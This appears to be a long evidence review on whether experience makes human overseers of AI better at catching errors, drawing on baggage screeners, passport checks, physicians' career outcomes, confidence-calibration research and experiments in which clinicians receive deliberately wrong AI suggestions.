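Airport security officers check X-ray images of bags for weapons, explosives and other prohibited items. Newcomers have a lot to learn because everyday objects can look very different in an X-ray. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 certified screeners with 31 students on X-ray images, half of which contained a gun or knife. The screeners had a higher d′, which means they were better at telling images with a weapon from images without one, rather than just quicker to suspect a bag. They had been in the job for about 16 months on average, and none for more than three years, so the study shows that new screeners become skilled but not whether they continue to improve.

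Much of the improvement seems to come from computer practice away from the checkpoint. Chavaillaz and colleagues cite a four-year study of 5,717 screeners in which detection improved with hours of computer-based training. The gains were large up to about 50 hours and much smaller after that. In tests that followed the same screeners through months of routine computer training, detection also improved strongly.

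This makes any link between tenure and detection hard to interpret. European rules require at least six hours of image-recognition training and testing every six months. A screener at that minimum rate would need about four years to accumulate 50 hours, leaving aside initial training. A four-year veteran might then detect more than a recruit because of those 50 hours, even if they had learned nothing from thousands of hours at the checkpoint. Age complicates the link in the opposite direction, because older screeners tend to detect somewhat fewer threats, and additional years in the job do not make up for the difference.

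Differences in natural ability also persist after the early period of learning. Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger (2006), in *Increased Detection Performance in Airport Security Screening Using the X-Ray ORT*, studied screeners who had been in the job for at least a year. Those the airport had chosen with the help of an aptitude test detected more threats than colleagues it had hired without one. The test uses images in which a gun or knife may appear at an odd angle, under other objects or in a crowded bag. Hardmeier and colleagues argue that training can only partly improve how well people cope with these difficulties.

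### Why people miss what is rare

Targets are far more common in most of these tests than in real work. Half of the lists that White and colleagues used contained the applicant, while by one estimate only about 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. People miss more targets when targets are rare. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1% in an artificial baggage-screening task quadrupled the miss rate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% among radiologists and 95% among baggage screeners.

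Part of the cause is that screeners shift their threshold for reporting something. Suppose a certain dark shape is ten times as common in images of bags with a weapon as in those of bags without one. If half of all bags contain a weapon, a bag with that shape contains one about 91% of the time. If one bag in a hundred does, the figure falls to about 9%. A screener who wants to be right as often as possible should stop the bag in the first situation and let it through in the second, although the image is the same. Aiming to be right as often as possible would be a bad policy for an airport, where a missed bomb is far worse than a needless search.

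Searchers may also give up too soon. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how people who seldom find a target decide more quickly that nothing is there and look at fewer of the objects in the bag. Skill at recognising threats doesn't help with objects a screener never looks at. Giving up early seems to matter less when there are only two faces to compare. Weatherford and colleagues note that experiments on identity checks have consistently failed to find this effect, and that a shift in threshold explains the results better.

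Experience might protect people from this effect or make it worse. An officer who has seen almost nothing but genuine documents for ten years may have learnt to explain away any difference between a face and its photograph. Weatherford and colleagues tested both possibilities in three experiments. In one, 24 people with at least a year's experience of checking identity cards and 54 people without it each judged 100 pairs of photographs. Fakes made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the pairs, depending on the group.

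Professionals and non-professionals alike accepted more of the fakes when fakes were rare and rejected more of the genuine cards when genuine cards were rare. Across the three experiments, the type of security job, employment history and training made no difference. However, the experiment with 24 professionals was small, and the researchers recruited them through an online panel and relied on what the professionals reported about their own careers.

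This effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, between long stretches in which targets were rare, but it also increased false alarms. Many airports project images of fictional threats onto real bags, which makes targets more frequent and, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* points out, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely receive.

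Overseers of AI should have the same problem, and it should get worse as the systems improve. If an AI system's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, its overseer will probably catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, even if those errors are no harder to see. A test in which half the answers are wrong could therefore make an overseer look considerably better than they are at work.

A passport officer who checks 60 lists a day, with one fraud in every 400 lists, would meet a fraudulent application about once every seven working days. In the 2015 test, the applicant's earlier photograph appeared 90 times in about forty minutes. White and colleagues warn that accuracy in daily work may be substantially lower than the 48% they measured, and suggest inserting known matches into officers' ordinary lists to measure it.

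## Clinicians' records and the length of their careers

Hospital records show what doctors did over entire careers and what happened to their patients, while tests show how well people judge a prepared set of cases. The records are only indirect evidence about overseers of AI, because these doctors were treating people rather than checking a machine. But the records cover millions of cases, including serious ones that no examiner could stage.

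### Two reviews that disagree

*Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) collected studies published between 1966 and mid-2004 that related doctors' knowledge or quality of care to their age or years in practice. In 32 of the studies' 62 evaluations, performance fell with experience on every outcome measured, and in another 13 it fell on some outcomes. Performance improved on every outcome in only one evaluation.

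In *Physicians’ clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality*, Ajmi and Aase (2021) searched for studies published from June 2004 to November 2020 and found a very different pattern.

| As experience increased, performance | Evaluations up to 2004 | Evaluations from 2004 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Fell on some or all outcomes | 45 (73%) | 14 (22%) |
| Rose, then fell | 2 (3%) | not counted separately |
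| Did not change | 13 (21%) | 22 (35%) |
| Rose on some or all outcomes | 2 (3%) | 27 (43%) |

Both reviews counted how many results pointed in each direction but did not combine the effect sizes, so a survey of a few dozen doctors had the same weight as a study of a million patients. Ajmi and Aase concluded that experience had no clear overall link to quality.

Much of the disagreement comes from what the studies measured. Only 7 of the earlier evaluations looked at what happened to patients. Another 12 tested doctors' knowledge, and the other 43 checked whether doctors followed accepted standards for tests, prevention or treatment. Most of the later studies measured patients' health, and the two reviews' results on health differ less than their overall results.

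The reviews also defined experience differently. Choudhry and colleagues counted years in practice or age, while Ajmi and Aase also accepted the number of cases a doctor had handled. Some of the favorable results in Ajmi and Aase's later review therefore concern the number of cases rather than years in practice.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

All 12 knowledge studies found that doctors with longer careers knew less. In one study that Choudhry and colleagues describe, researchers asked 1,211 doctors about treatments for heart attacks. Doctors under 40 were more likely to believe in drugs that trials had shown to save lives, such as aspirin, and less likely to believe in one that trials had discredited.

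Choudhry and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that doctors acquire their "toolkits" in training and may not update them regularly, so these doctors had not necessarily forgotten anything. Three of the 12 studies, published between 1987 and 1991, tested knowledge of HIV and AIDS, which the older doctors could not have learnt about at medical school. Overseers have the same problem whenever a company replaces its AI model.

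Following guidelines is also different from being good at diagnosis. A doctor may depart from a guideline because their knowledge is out of date, or because they have seen many similar patients and know that the usual treatment will not suit this one. Ajmi and Aase point out that most studies would count both as poor care. Choudhry and colleagues accept that experienced doctors might be better at diagnosis or at managing complex cases, and that researchers had not rigorously tested either possibility.

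### Surgeons and other doctors

The evidence that experience helps is stronger in surgery. Ajmi and Aase found 11 studies of safety, which mostly means complications and other harm to patients. Six linked experience to safer care, and four of those covered only surgical patients. The other five found no link.

In a study of childbirth, complication rates fell by 0.21% for each year of the doctor's first decade in practice, 0.11% for each year of the second and 0.05% for each year of the third. The doctors apparently kept improving for thirty years, but most of the gain came in the first decade.

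A more recent review, *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026), also found a difference between surgery and other care. It examined 17 studies with 7.3 million participants. Older surgeons' patients were generally less likely to die, although the differences were inconsistent and often small enough to be due to chance. Only three studies covered non-surgical care, and in those, younger doctors' patients seemed less likely to die.

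Feedback could explain this difference. A surgeon who cuts a blood vessel sees the bleeding at once and often hears about an infection within days. A doctor who chooses the wrong drug for a chronic illness may never find out, because the patient gets worse slowly and for many possible reasons. But surgery also depends on manual skill, which may improve in ways that judgement does not. Older surgeons may choose easier patients, and those who notice their results getting worse may stop operating. Heybati and colleagues rated the risk of bias as severe or critical in 7 of the 17 studies, so the difference itself is uncertain.

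### Years or cases?

A doctor with a long career may have treated few patients recently, and a large American study suggests that this matters. Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues (2017), in *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US*, studied hospitalists, doctors who specialise in treating patients admitted to hospital. Hospitalists work scheduled shifts, so which one a patient gets depends largely on when the patient arrives. This makes it less likely that older doctors were treating sicker people, and the patients of older and younger doctors had similar characteristics.

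The study covered 736,537 admissions of patients aged 65 or over. After adjustment for differences between patients, doctors and hospitals, 10.8% of patients died within 30 days if their doctor was under 40, compared with 12.1% if the doctor was 60 or older. That is about one extra death for every 77 patients. The researchers then grouped the doctors by how many patients they admitted in a year.

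| Doctor's admissions per year | Change in the odds of death for each additional ten years of the doctor's age |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 90 | 19% higher |
| About 90 to 200 | 6% higher |
| More than about 200 | 1% higher, which could be chance |

Among the busiest doctors, age made no detectable difference to patient mortality, which was also lowest overall in this group. This fits Tsugawa and colleagues' suspicion that treating many patients helps doctors maintain their knowledge and skills. But the researchers did not assign the doctors' workloads. A 65-year-old who sees few patients may have cut back because of poor health, and a hospital may give more work to the doctors it trusts most. The hospitalist specialty dates only from the 1990s, so some of the older doctors had probably spent much of their careers doing other work, and their age may be a poor measure of their experience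 in this job.

Ajmi and Aase describe a similar pattern in a study of 356 cardiologists who open blocked arteries. Higher caseloads were associated with lower patient mortality, but more years since medical school were not. But in a study of heart attack patients, which Choudhry and colleagues considered the strongest of its kind, mortality rose by 0.5% for every year since the doctor had graduated, even after the researchers accounted for patient volume. By contrast, a study of heart bypass operations found lower mortality among patients whose surgeons were over 45, regardless of the surgeons' caseload.

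Seeing more patients doesn't always help either. According to *Clinician Volume and Outcomes Among Patients Admitted to Nursing Homes*, patients recovering in American nursing homes did about as well with clinicians who saw few such patients as with those who saw many. More than half of the clinicians saw fewer than ten a year, so few may have had enough practice to get better results.

When seeing more cases does help, most of the benefit may come from the first few hundred. In *Quality of care associated with number of cases seen*, researchers in Japan asked 263 trainee doctors how they would manage five patients described on paper. The quality of the answers rose rapidly over the first 100 to 200 cases a trainee had seen, then levelled off. The study compared different trainees at one time, so the better ones may simply have sought out more patients.

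Hospitalists who treat many patients also get feedback, because they usually see the same patient again the next day and can tell whether the treatment is working. Not every overseer who makes many decisions gets such feedback. The Australian passport staff, for example, handled many cases but seldom got it.

### Why older and younger doctors are hard to compare

Most of these studies compare different doctors at a single point in time, which can make experience look harmful or helpful even if no doctor has changed.

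Choudhry and colleagues acknowledged that a cohort effect, meaning a difference between doctors who trained at different times, might explain their findings. Suppose that doctors who graduated in 1980 follow 70% of current recommendations throughout their careers, those who graduated in 1990 follow 80%, and those who graduated in 2000 follow 90%. A survey in 2005 would find that doctors with 25 years' experience follow 70% of the recommendations and those with 5 years' experience follow 90%. Doctors would seem to get worse by one percentage point a year, even though the difference came entirely from improvements in medical schools. If a cohort effect does explain the findings, the younger doctors of 2005 would not go on to do as badly as their elders. Ajmi and Aase suggest that this effect is one reason for the better results in later studies, because many of the doctors trained under the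 oldest standards had retired by then.

Departures can also distort the comparison, as they could have among the passport staff. Suppose that half of 100 new overseers catch 60% of errors and the other half catch 80%, so the average is 70%. If half of the weaker group leaves over the next ten years and everyone else stays, the average among those who remain will be about 73%, even if no one has improved. This could matter among hospitalists, who change jobs more often than other specialists, according to surveys cited in *Practice Trends and Characteristics of US Hospitalists From 2012 to 2018* (Ryskina, Shultz and colleagues, 2021). High turnover alone does not show whether the weaker or the stronger doctors are leaving.

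Senior doctors may also treat different patients. If a hospital sends its most difficult cases to its most experienced surgeon, that surgeon may lose more patients than a mediocre colleague. Researchers adjust for age, diagnosis and other illnesses, but they can't adjust for what the records leave out, such as how frail a patient looked on arrival. A company would have the same problem if it gave its hardest AI outputs to its longest-serving reviewers and then compared everyone's error rates.

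Even when doctors treat similar patients, an average over all of them may hide differences in skill, because most patients will do equally well with any competent doctor. Ajmi and Aase found only one study that separated patients by risk. It covered 66,933 emergency admissions, and patients of doctors with more than 20 years' experience had lower mortality only if they were high-risk. A study of American emergency departments, summarised in ERcast's *Clinical Perspectives Podcast Preview*, also found a difference only in the more serious cases, but there the older doctors did worse. The first study measured years of experience and the second measured age, so an experienced doctor in middle age might do well in both. The only conclusion both support is that researchers should look for differences in skill among the hard cases, which for an overseer are mostly the outputs that the AI got wrong.

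### Following the same doctors over time

Following the same people over time avoids some of these problems. AJMC, an American journal of health care management, describes a study that tracked 3,860 hospitalists from their first year in the job. All of them continued for at least four years, so the departure of weak doctors could not make the group look better over time. Differences between cohorts could not do so either, because the researchers compared each group of doctors with itself.

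In the doctors' first year, 10.5% of their patients died within 30 days of admission, compared with 10.0% in their second year. After adjustment for differences between patients and hospitals, the odds of death were 10% lower in the second year and changed little after that. This fits the early plateau that Ericsson described in other professions.

Following the same doctors over time has its own weakness, which is that hospital care may change while they gain experience. If hospitals became safer between 2009 and 2010, a doctor who started in 2009 would seem to have learnt something. Steadily improving care is an unlikely explanation in this study, because it should have continued to reduce mortality in the third and fourth years. The study also can't show what happens to the same doctors at 60. Both this result and that of Tsugawa and colleagues would fit a pattern of early gain, a long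 plateau and a late decline among doctors who see few patients.

Doctors may have more to learn when a procedure is dangerous. *Association of mortality and physician experience in prehospital anaesthesia* is a study of new doctors on Finnish emergency helicopters, who sometimes have to anaesthetise patients before they reach hospital. The researchers counted how many of these procedures each doctor had done before treating a given patient. Of the patients whose doctors had done the fewest, 38% died within 30 days, compared with 26% of those whose doctors had done the most. After adjusting for differences between patients, the odds of death were 41% lower for patients of the most experienced doctors, with a plausible range of 6% to 62%. Some of this reduction may be due to weaker doctors leaving before they had done many procedures.

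### Noticing what is wrong

Whether a patient survives a hospital stay depends on much more than the doctor's ability to notice problems, which is the part of the job most like overseeing AI. A few studies come closer to measuring that ability.

One study that Ajmi and Aase describe examined 829 emergency cases that had ended badly, for example in a death or a complaint. Other doctors reviewed each case to decide whether the treating doctor had made an error of thinking. Treating doctors with at least a year and a half of experience were about a third less likely to have made one. This again suggests that doctors learn early in their careers. A review by colleagues is also less likely than a checklist to count a sensible exception as an error.

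The results are less encouraging later in a career. Choudhry and colleagues include a study of 278 psychiatrists in which each additional ten years of age or practice reduced the odds of correctly diagnosing depression by 41%. If a psychiatrist had a 75% chance of getting the diagnosis right, a colleague with ten more years would have a chance of about 64%. The psychiatrists were judging written cases, and a panel of four experts had decided the correct answers, so older psychiatrists may have been applying older definitions. That explanation is less plausible for doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In a study of 104,618 patients described by Ajmi and Aase, doctors less than nine years out of training had a detection rate 6% higher than those with 27 to 51 years in practice. This difference could still be a cohort effect if younger doctors learnt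 a better technique.

Checking a fluent but misleading text is perhaps the closest medical equivalent to checking the output of a language model. In *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, doctors read summaries of medical studies, some of which claimed more than the results supported. Older doctors were worse at judging the overstated summaries. Doctors who had led research projects were better at it, but they also tended to be too critical of sound summaries, so part of their advantage may have come from objecting more readily rather than from being better at detecting overstatement.

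### What a record reveals about one doctor

Even if records show how experience affects doctors on average, they are a poor guide to any particular doctor. The hospitalists in *Variation in Length of Stay and Outcomes among Hospitalized Patients* had a median of 98 Medicare admissions each in the data, and 7.7% of patients died within 30 days. A typical doctor would therefore expect seven or eight deaths. If every doctor were equally skilled and had equally sick patients, about one in four would still have fewer than five deaths or more than ten by chance. Doctors who tried to learn from their own mortality figures would have the same difficulty, because a bad year might be due to poor judgement, sicker patients or bad luck.

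Several of the studies that Ajmi and Aase reviewed nevertheless found large differences between doctors that neither age nor years of experience could explain. White and colleagues found a similar pattern among passport staff.

Some hospitals now test doctors directly. *Promoting Fairness in Screening Programs for Late-Career Practitioners* (Kramer, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes programmes that examine the mental and physical abilities doctors need for their work, usually once doctors reach a certain age. Such a programme may detect decline in a 70-year-old, but it will not identify a 40-year-old who has always performed poorly.

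## Whether confidence tracks accuracy as experience grows

Hospital records show what happened to patients but not how sure their doctors were. Psychologists have compared people's confidence with their accuracy for decades, and in recent experiments participants can also accept or reject an AI system's answers.

### More material, more confidence

In the classic experiment, *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*, Oskamp (1965) gave psychologists and students a patient's history in instalments and asked them the same questions about the patient after each one. As they read more, they became much more confident in their answers but hardly any more accurate. The result is only indirect evidence about people with long experience, because the participants were learning more about one patient rather than gaining years of practice.

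Doctors' confidence also falls too little when cases are harder. In *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests*, Meyer, Payne and colleagues (2013) asked physicians to diagnose patients described on paper. The physicians got far fewer of the hard cases right than the easy ones, but were only slightly less confident about the hard ones. Miller, Spengler and Spengler (2015), however, combined many studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* and found a positive but weak link between confidence and accuracy.

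An overseer can be well calibrated on average and still be badly overconfident about hard cases. Suppose someone checks 100 AI outputs, 90 easy to judge and 10 hard, and is right about 95% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 89.5%. If they say they are 90% sure every time, their confidence nearly matches their overall accuracy, but it is 50 percentage points too high on the hard outputs. As an AI system improves, a larger share of its remaining errors may be hard to judge.

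### Twenty minutes of research

A recent experiment resembles Oskamp's, except that participants assessed an AI system's answer instead of a patient. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hired 106 freelancers in Britain to judge 48 questions each over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers, and the subjects were contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language.

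For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and revised their estimates. After researching the question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI, they gave their final estimates. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always, and its actual accuracy was 75%.

After researching the model's answer, participants were more confident in it, even when it was wrong. Their research helped somewhat, because their confidence rose less when the model was wrong than when it was right. But many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support. One participant found nothing that specifically disputed a wrong answer and concluded that the AI must be correct.

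Half of the participants also received research suggestions written by the same model, but these did not improve the results. Experts examined the suggestions for questions the model had got wrong and thought only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Participants answered about 73% of the questions correctly with the model's suggestions and 74% without them, while accepting every suggestion would have scored 75%. They must therefore have rejected roughly as many right answers as they corrected wrong ones. For example, a person who corrected 4 of the model's 12 wrong answers and rejected 5 of its 36 right ones would get 35 of 48 right, or 73%.

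Participants with legal or medical experience did not do significantly better, but the researchers tested this across all 48 questions, so they could easily have missed a lawyer's advantage on the legal ones. The participants were also mostly judging subjects they didn't know, and Recchia and colleagues accept that the bias might be weaker among experts.

They also reanalysed an earlier experiment that had seemed encouraging for oversight, because people working with a language model outscored both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, people did best when they exchanged few messages with the model, which suggests that many answered what they knew and trusted the model with the rest. This strategy works while people know things that the model doesn't, but it won't help them find errors in subjects they don't know. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations,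 so talking more with the model did not necessarily make people less accurate.

People's confidence can also come from the AI. In a test with logic puzzles, 184 participants were more likely to accept a wrong answer if the AI expressed high confidence in it (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026, *Too Sure for Our Own Good*). *Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025) cites earlier research which found that people's confidence in their own judgement moves towards the confidence an AI displays, and that the shift can last after they stop using it. Someone who works for a year with a very confident system might therefore become surer of themselves without learning anything.

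### Confidence in oneself

Confidence in the AI leads overseers to accept its errors, but confidence in their own judgement can have the opposite effect. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, measured ability and calibration in 732 people recruited online. Each participant saw 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person pictured was over 21. Some also saw an AI system's estimate next to half of the photographs.

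When people judged ages from photographs without AI, 79.5% were overconfident, and average confidence across all participants exceeded accuracy by 10.6 percentage points. They weren't told during the test whether they were right. They had no special training, but people judge one another's ages all the time and often never learn the answer, so in a sense they had years of practice without feedback. The researchers chose photographs that were fairly hard to judge, and people tend to look more overconfident on hard tasks, so overconfidence might be lower with easier photographs.

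The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone. Its help raised average accuracy by 6.9 points, from 65.5%, but 68% of those who received it still did worse than they would have by copying its answers. Among people of equal ability, those who were better calibrated gained more. People with low ability who knew it was low gained the most, nearly 10 points.

Overconfident people benefited less from the AI when it was right because they overruled it too often, while less confident people did worse when it was wrong because they followed it. An overconfident overseer might therefore catch a few more errors than an equally skilled but less confident colleague, but also reject more correct outputs. In signal detection terms, self-confidence may mainly change the threshold for rejecting an answer without changing sensitivity, the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

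Caplin and colleagues also found that the least able people were among the worst calibrated. This is partly because calibration depends on accuracy as well as confidence. If two people both say they are 75% sure, and one is right 75% of the time and the other 60%, the second is overconfident by 15 points only because they are less accurate. A newcomer could likewise become better calibrated by improving at the task while staying just as confident.

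### A little knowledge of AI

Overconfidence may be mainly a problem for beginners. In *Overconfidence Among Beginners* (2018), psychologists Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning described a "beginner's bubble", in which people who know nothing about a task are cautious, but a little learning makes them think they understand it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, predicted the same pattern for knowledge of AI. People with no background in AI would distrust it, people with a little would rely on it too much, and people with a lot would know when to question it.

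The researchers tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

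The researchers combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into a single scale. After AI advice, people at the bottom of the scale changed their answer about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people in the middle and 16% for those at the top. The pattern was similar for knowledge, familiarity and experience taken separately.

| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
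|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curve fits the prediction, but it shows how often people changed their minds, and changing one's mind after good advice is not a mistake. Horowitz and Kahn also did not ask people how sure they were. They measured self-confidence by each person's score in the practice rounds, which is a measure of accuracy. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both AI knowledge questions correctly, so the estimate for the most knowledgeable is unreliable.

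A later experiment examined responses to good and bad advice separately. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong on the easier aircraft, cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the comparison group 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

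The cadets were no better at accepting good advice. In both groups, people rejected correct advice in about 45% of the cases where the AI disagreed with their first answer. The cadets did pay more attention to evidence about the system's quality. Across AI and human advisers, they changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The young civilians changed their answers at nearly the same rate under both descriptions.

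The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, but Kahn and colleagues found that AI background did not predict who would follow bad advice. They tested for a steady rise or fall, though, so they could have missed a rise followed by a fall. They suspect that military training helped the cadets. The cadets also answered in 2025, three years after the civilians, and may have taken the task more seriously. Their average age was about 23, so the results show little about the effects of a long career.

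### People who say they are good with AI

Self-assessment is a poor substitute for a test. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), researchers ran a workshop on using language models critically and then gave students a science task. Students' ratings of their own skill with AI did not predict how carefully they used it or how well they did. The workshop hardly changed these ratings but had clearer effects on what students did. Part of the questionnaire asked about general thinking habits, and questions specific to language models might have predicted more.

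Cau and Spano found that people with higher AI literacy rated their own performance and abilities more highly. People who enjoy demanding mental work also rated themselves more highly, although they were no more accurate. An employer who asks applicants how well they understand AI may therefore select the more confident ones.

Heavy use of AI might even make self-assessment worse. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) links "heavy or unreflective" use to poorer calibration and weaker monitoring of one's own thinking. But heavy users can be reflective, such as an overseer who carefully checks hundreds of outputs a day.

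### Programmers' estimates of their own speed

The best-known case of experienced people misjudging their work with AI comes from a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on well-known software projects to which they regularly contributed. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI.

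The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, this means they expected to take 76 minutes and took 119. After doing the work, they still overestimated the time AI had saved by about 40 percentage points on average, which means they thought such a task had taken roughly 80 minutes.

These people knew their projects well, but they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. Einhorn and Hogarth's employer likewise never saw how the applicants it rejected would have performed. The trial measured speed, not the ability to catch errors, so it shows only that domain expertise doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs about one's own work with AI.

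The slowdown has probably disappeared since the first trial. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first. With AI, the returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, although both estimates were compatible with a small slowdown. The true savings were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand.

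As the tools have improved, the belief that AI saves time has probably become true, but nobody has shown that programmers have become better at judging how much time it saves. Similarly, a reviewer who has always trusted an AI system too much will look better calibrated after an upgrade makes the system more accurate, even if the reviewer's judgment hasn't improved.

Programmers' claims have also grown. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who had been programming for 12 years on average but using AI agents for only 7 months. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked in different ways about the value of their work, respondents reported median increases of between 1.4 and 2 times. The returning programmers' 18% time saving in the second trial amounts to working about 1.2 times as fast. Those programmers were different people using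 older tools, and the trial probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most, so some of the gap may be real progress.

In the survey, people with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains. They may have learnt to use the tools better or become more enthusiastic, or the people who gained most may have kept using the tools. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Seven people claimed that AI had multiplied the value of their work by at least ten on two or more questions. The researchers could examine the finished work of two of them, and were confident that both had overstated the gain.

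METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR weakly favours the view that knowing about the earlier trial made their estimates more accurate, but they may also have overcorrected, or they may do work in which AI helps less. METR (2026) was similarly cautious in its review of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic. It gave little weight to a survey of the company's staff, partly because it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

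### How much feedback helps

Weather forecasters are the standard example of professionals whose confidence matches their accuracy. They give each forecast a probability, such as a 70% chance of rain, and soon learn whether it rained, whatever they predicted. Overseers seldom get such prompt feedback, but forecasters differ from them in other ways too, so the comparison can't prove that feedback is why forecasters are well calibrated.

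A small amount of feedback may not correct overconfidence. Cau and Spano asked 128 people to make 20 predictions about other people's incomes and told them whether they were right. Overall, 90.6% were overconfident and only 0.8% were underconfident. In a second experiment, 159 people also learnt whether they were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. This did not improve the accuracy or calibration of the later predictions they made without AI.

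People who had AI help for the later predictions became more accurate. Those who answered first and then saw the AI's prediction also became better calibrated. But Cau and Spano attribute these gains to people copying the AI's answers and confidence rather than judging its advice critically. An employer who looked only at the scores might mistake this copying for better judgement.

Other training has worked better. Caplin and colleagues cite several studies in which it improved calibration, including one with sessions of less than an hour. In another, by Haddara and Rahnev (2022), feedback reduced people's bias but did not improve their sensitivity. Feedback might therefore teach an overconfident veteran to report lower confidence without helping a supervisor choose which cases to recheck.

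People can be overconfident without long experience. In two of these experiments, about eight or nine in ten people with no special training were already overconfident. The beginner's bubble may describe how people come to rely on AI, but the evidence for it among overseers is mainly a curve of changed answers. Poor feedback better explains why overconfidence lasts, since it fits both the forecasters' success and the programmers' mistake. However, Cau and Spano's results suggest that a few rounds of feedback won't cure overconfidence.

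None of these studies followed overseers for years while measuring both their confidence and the share of errors they caught. Overseers of AI may plausibly grow steadily more confident with each year in the job, but that is still a guess. An employer could test it by planting errors in the work that new and long-serving overseers review and asking them how sure they were of each decision.

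## Experiments in which the AI is sometimes wrong

Researchers have planted errors in AI advice to see who catches them, although in single sessions rather than over years of work. Most of these experiments are in medicine, where researchers can recruit both students and experienced clinicians and can use old cases with a confirmed diagnosis.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each one looked on the standard reporting scale. Each mammogram had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

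When the AI's suggestion was right, experience made almost no difference. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time, moderately experienced ones 81.3% and very experienced ones 82.3%. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. The very experienced group did more than twice as well as the inexperienced group in those cases, but still gave a wrong rating more than half the time.

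The very experienced radiologists were not simply more suspicious of the system. Anyone who gives a wrong rating after a right suggestion must have rejected the suggestion, so the false alarm rate was about 18% for the very experienced group and 20% for the inexperienced group. A higher catch rate with no more false alarms means greater sensitivity. (The real catch rates were probably somewhat higher than the accuracy figures, because a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong rating.)

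A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have been right on 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. Based on the figures above, overall accuracy was about 62% for the inexperienced group, 64% for the moderately experienced group and 71% for the very experienced group. Only the very experienced group did as well as it would have by copying every suggestion.

The very experienced group had five members. Their scores were fairly similar, so one outstanding reader probably doesn't explain the advantage, but five people can't tell us much about experienced radiologists in general. The AI was also simulated, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns that the experiment measured how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI, which may differ from how they work with a real tool. Because every mammogram came with a suggestion, we also can't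 tell how many of the 12 the radiologists would have got right on their own.

### Chest X-rays and the question of who gains

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians working with AI. In one of them, 140 radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with and without a real AI system's estimates. Some radiologists became more accurate with the AI and others less accurate. Neither years of experience, nor specialising in chest imaging, nor having used AI tools before reliably predicted who would gain. The AI's accuracy mattered more, since radiologists gained most where its estimates were closest to the truth.

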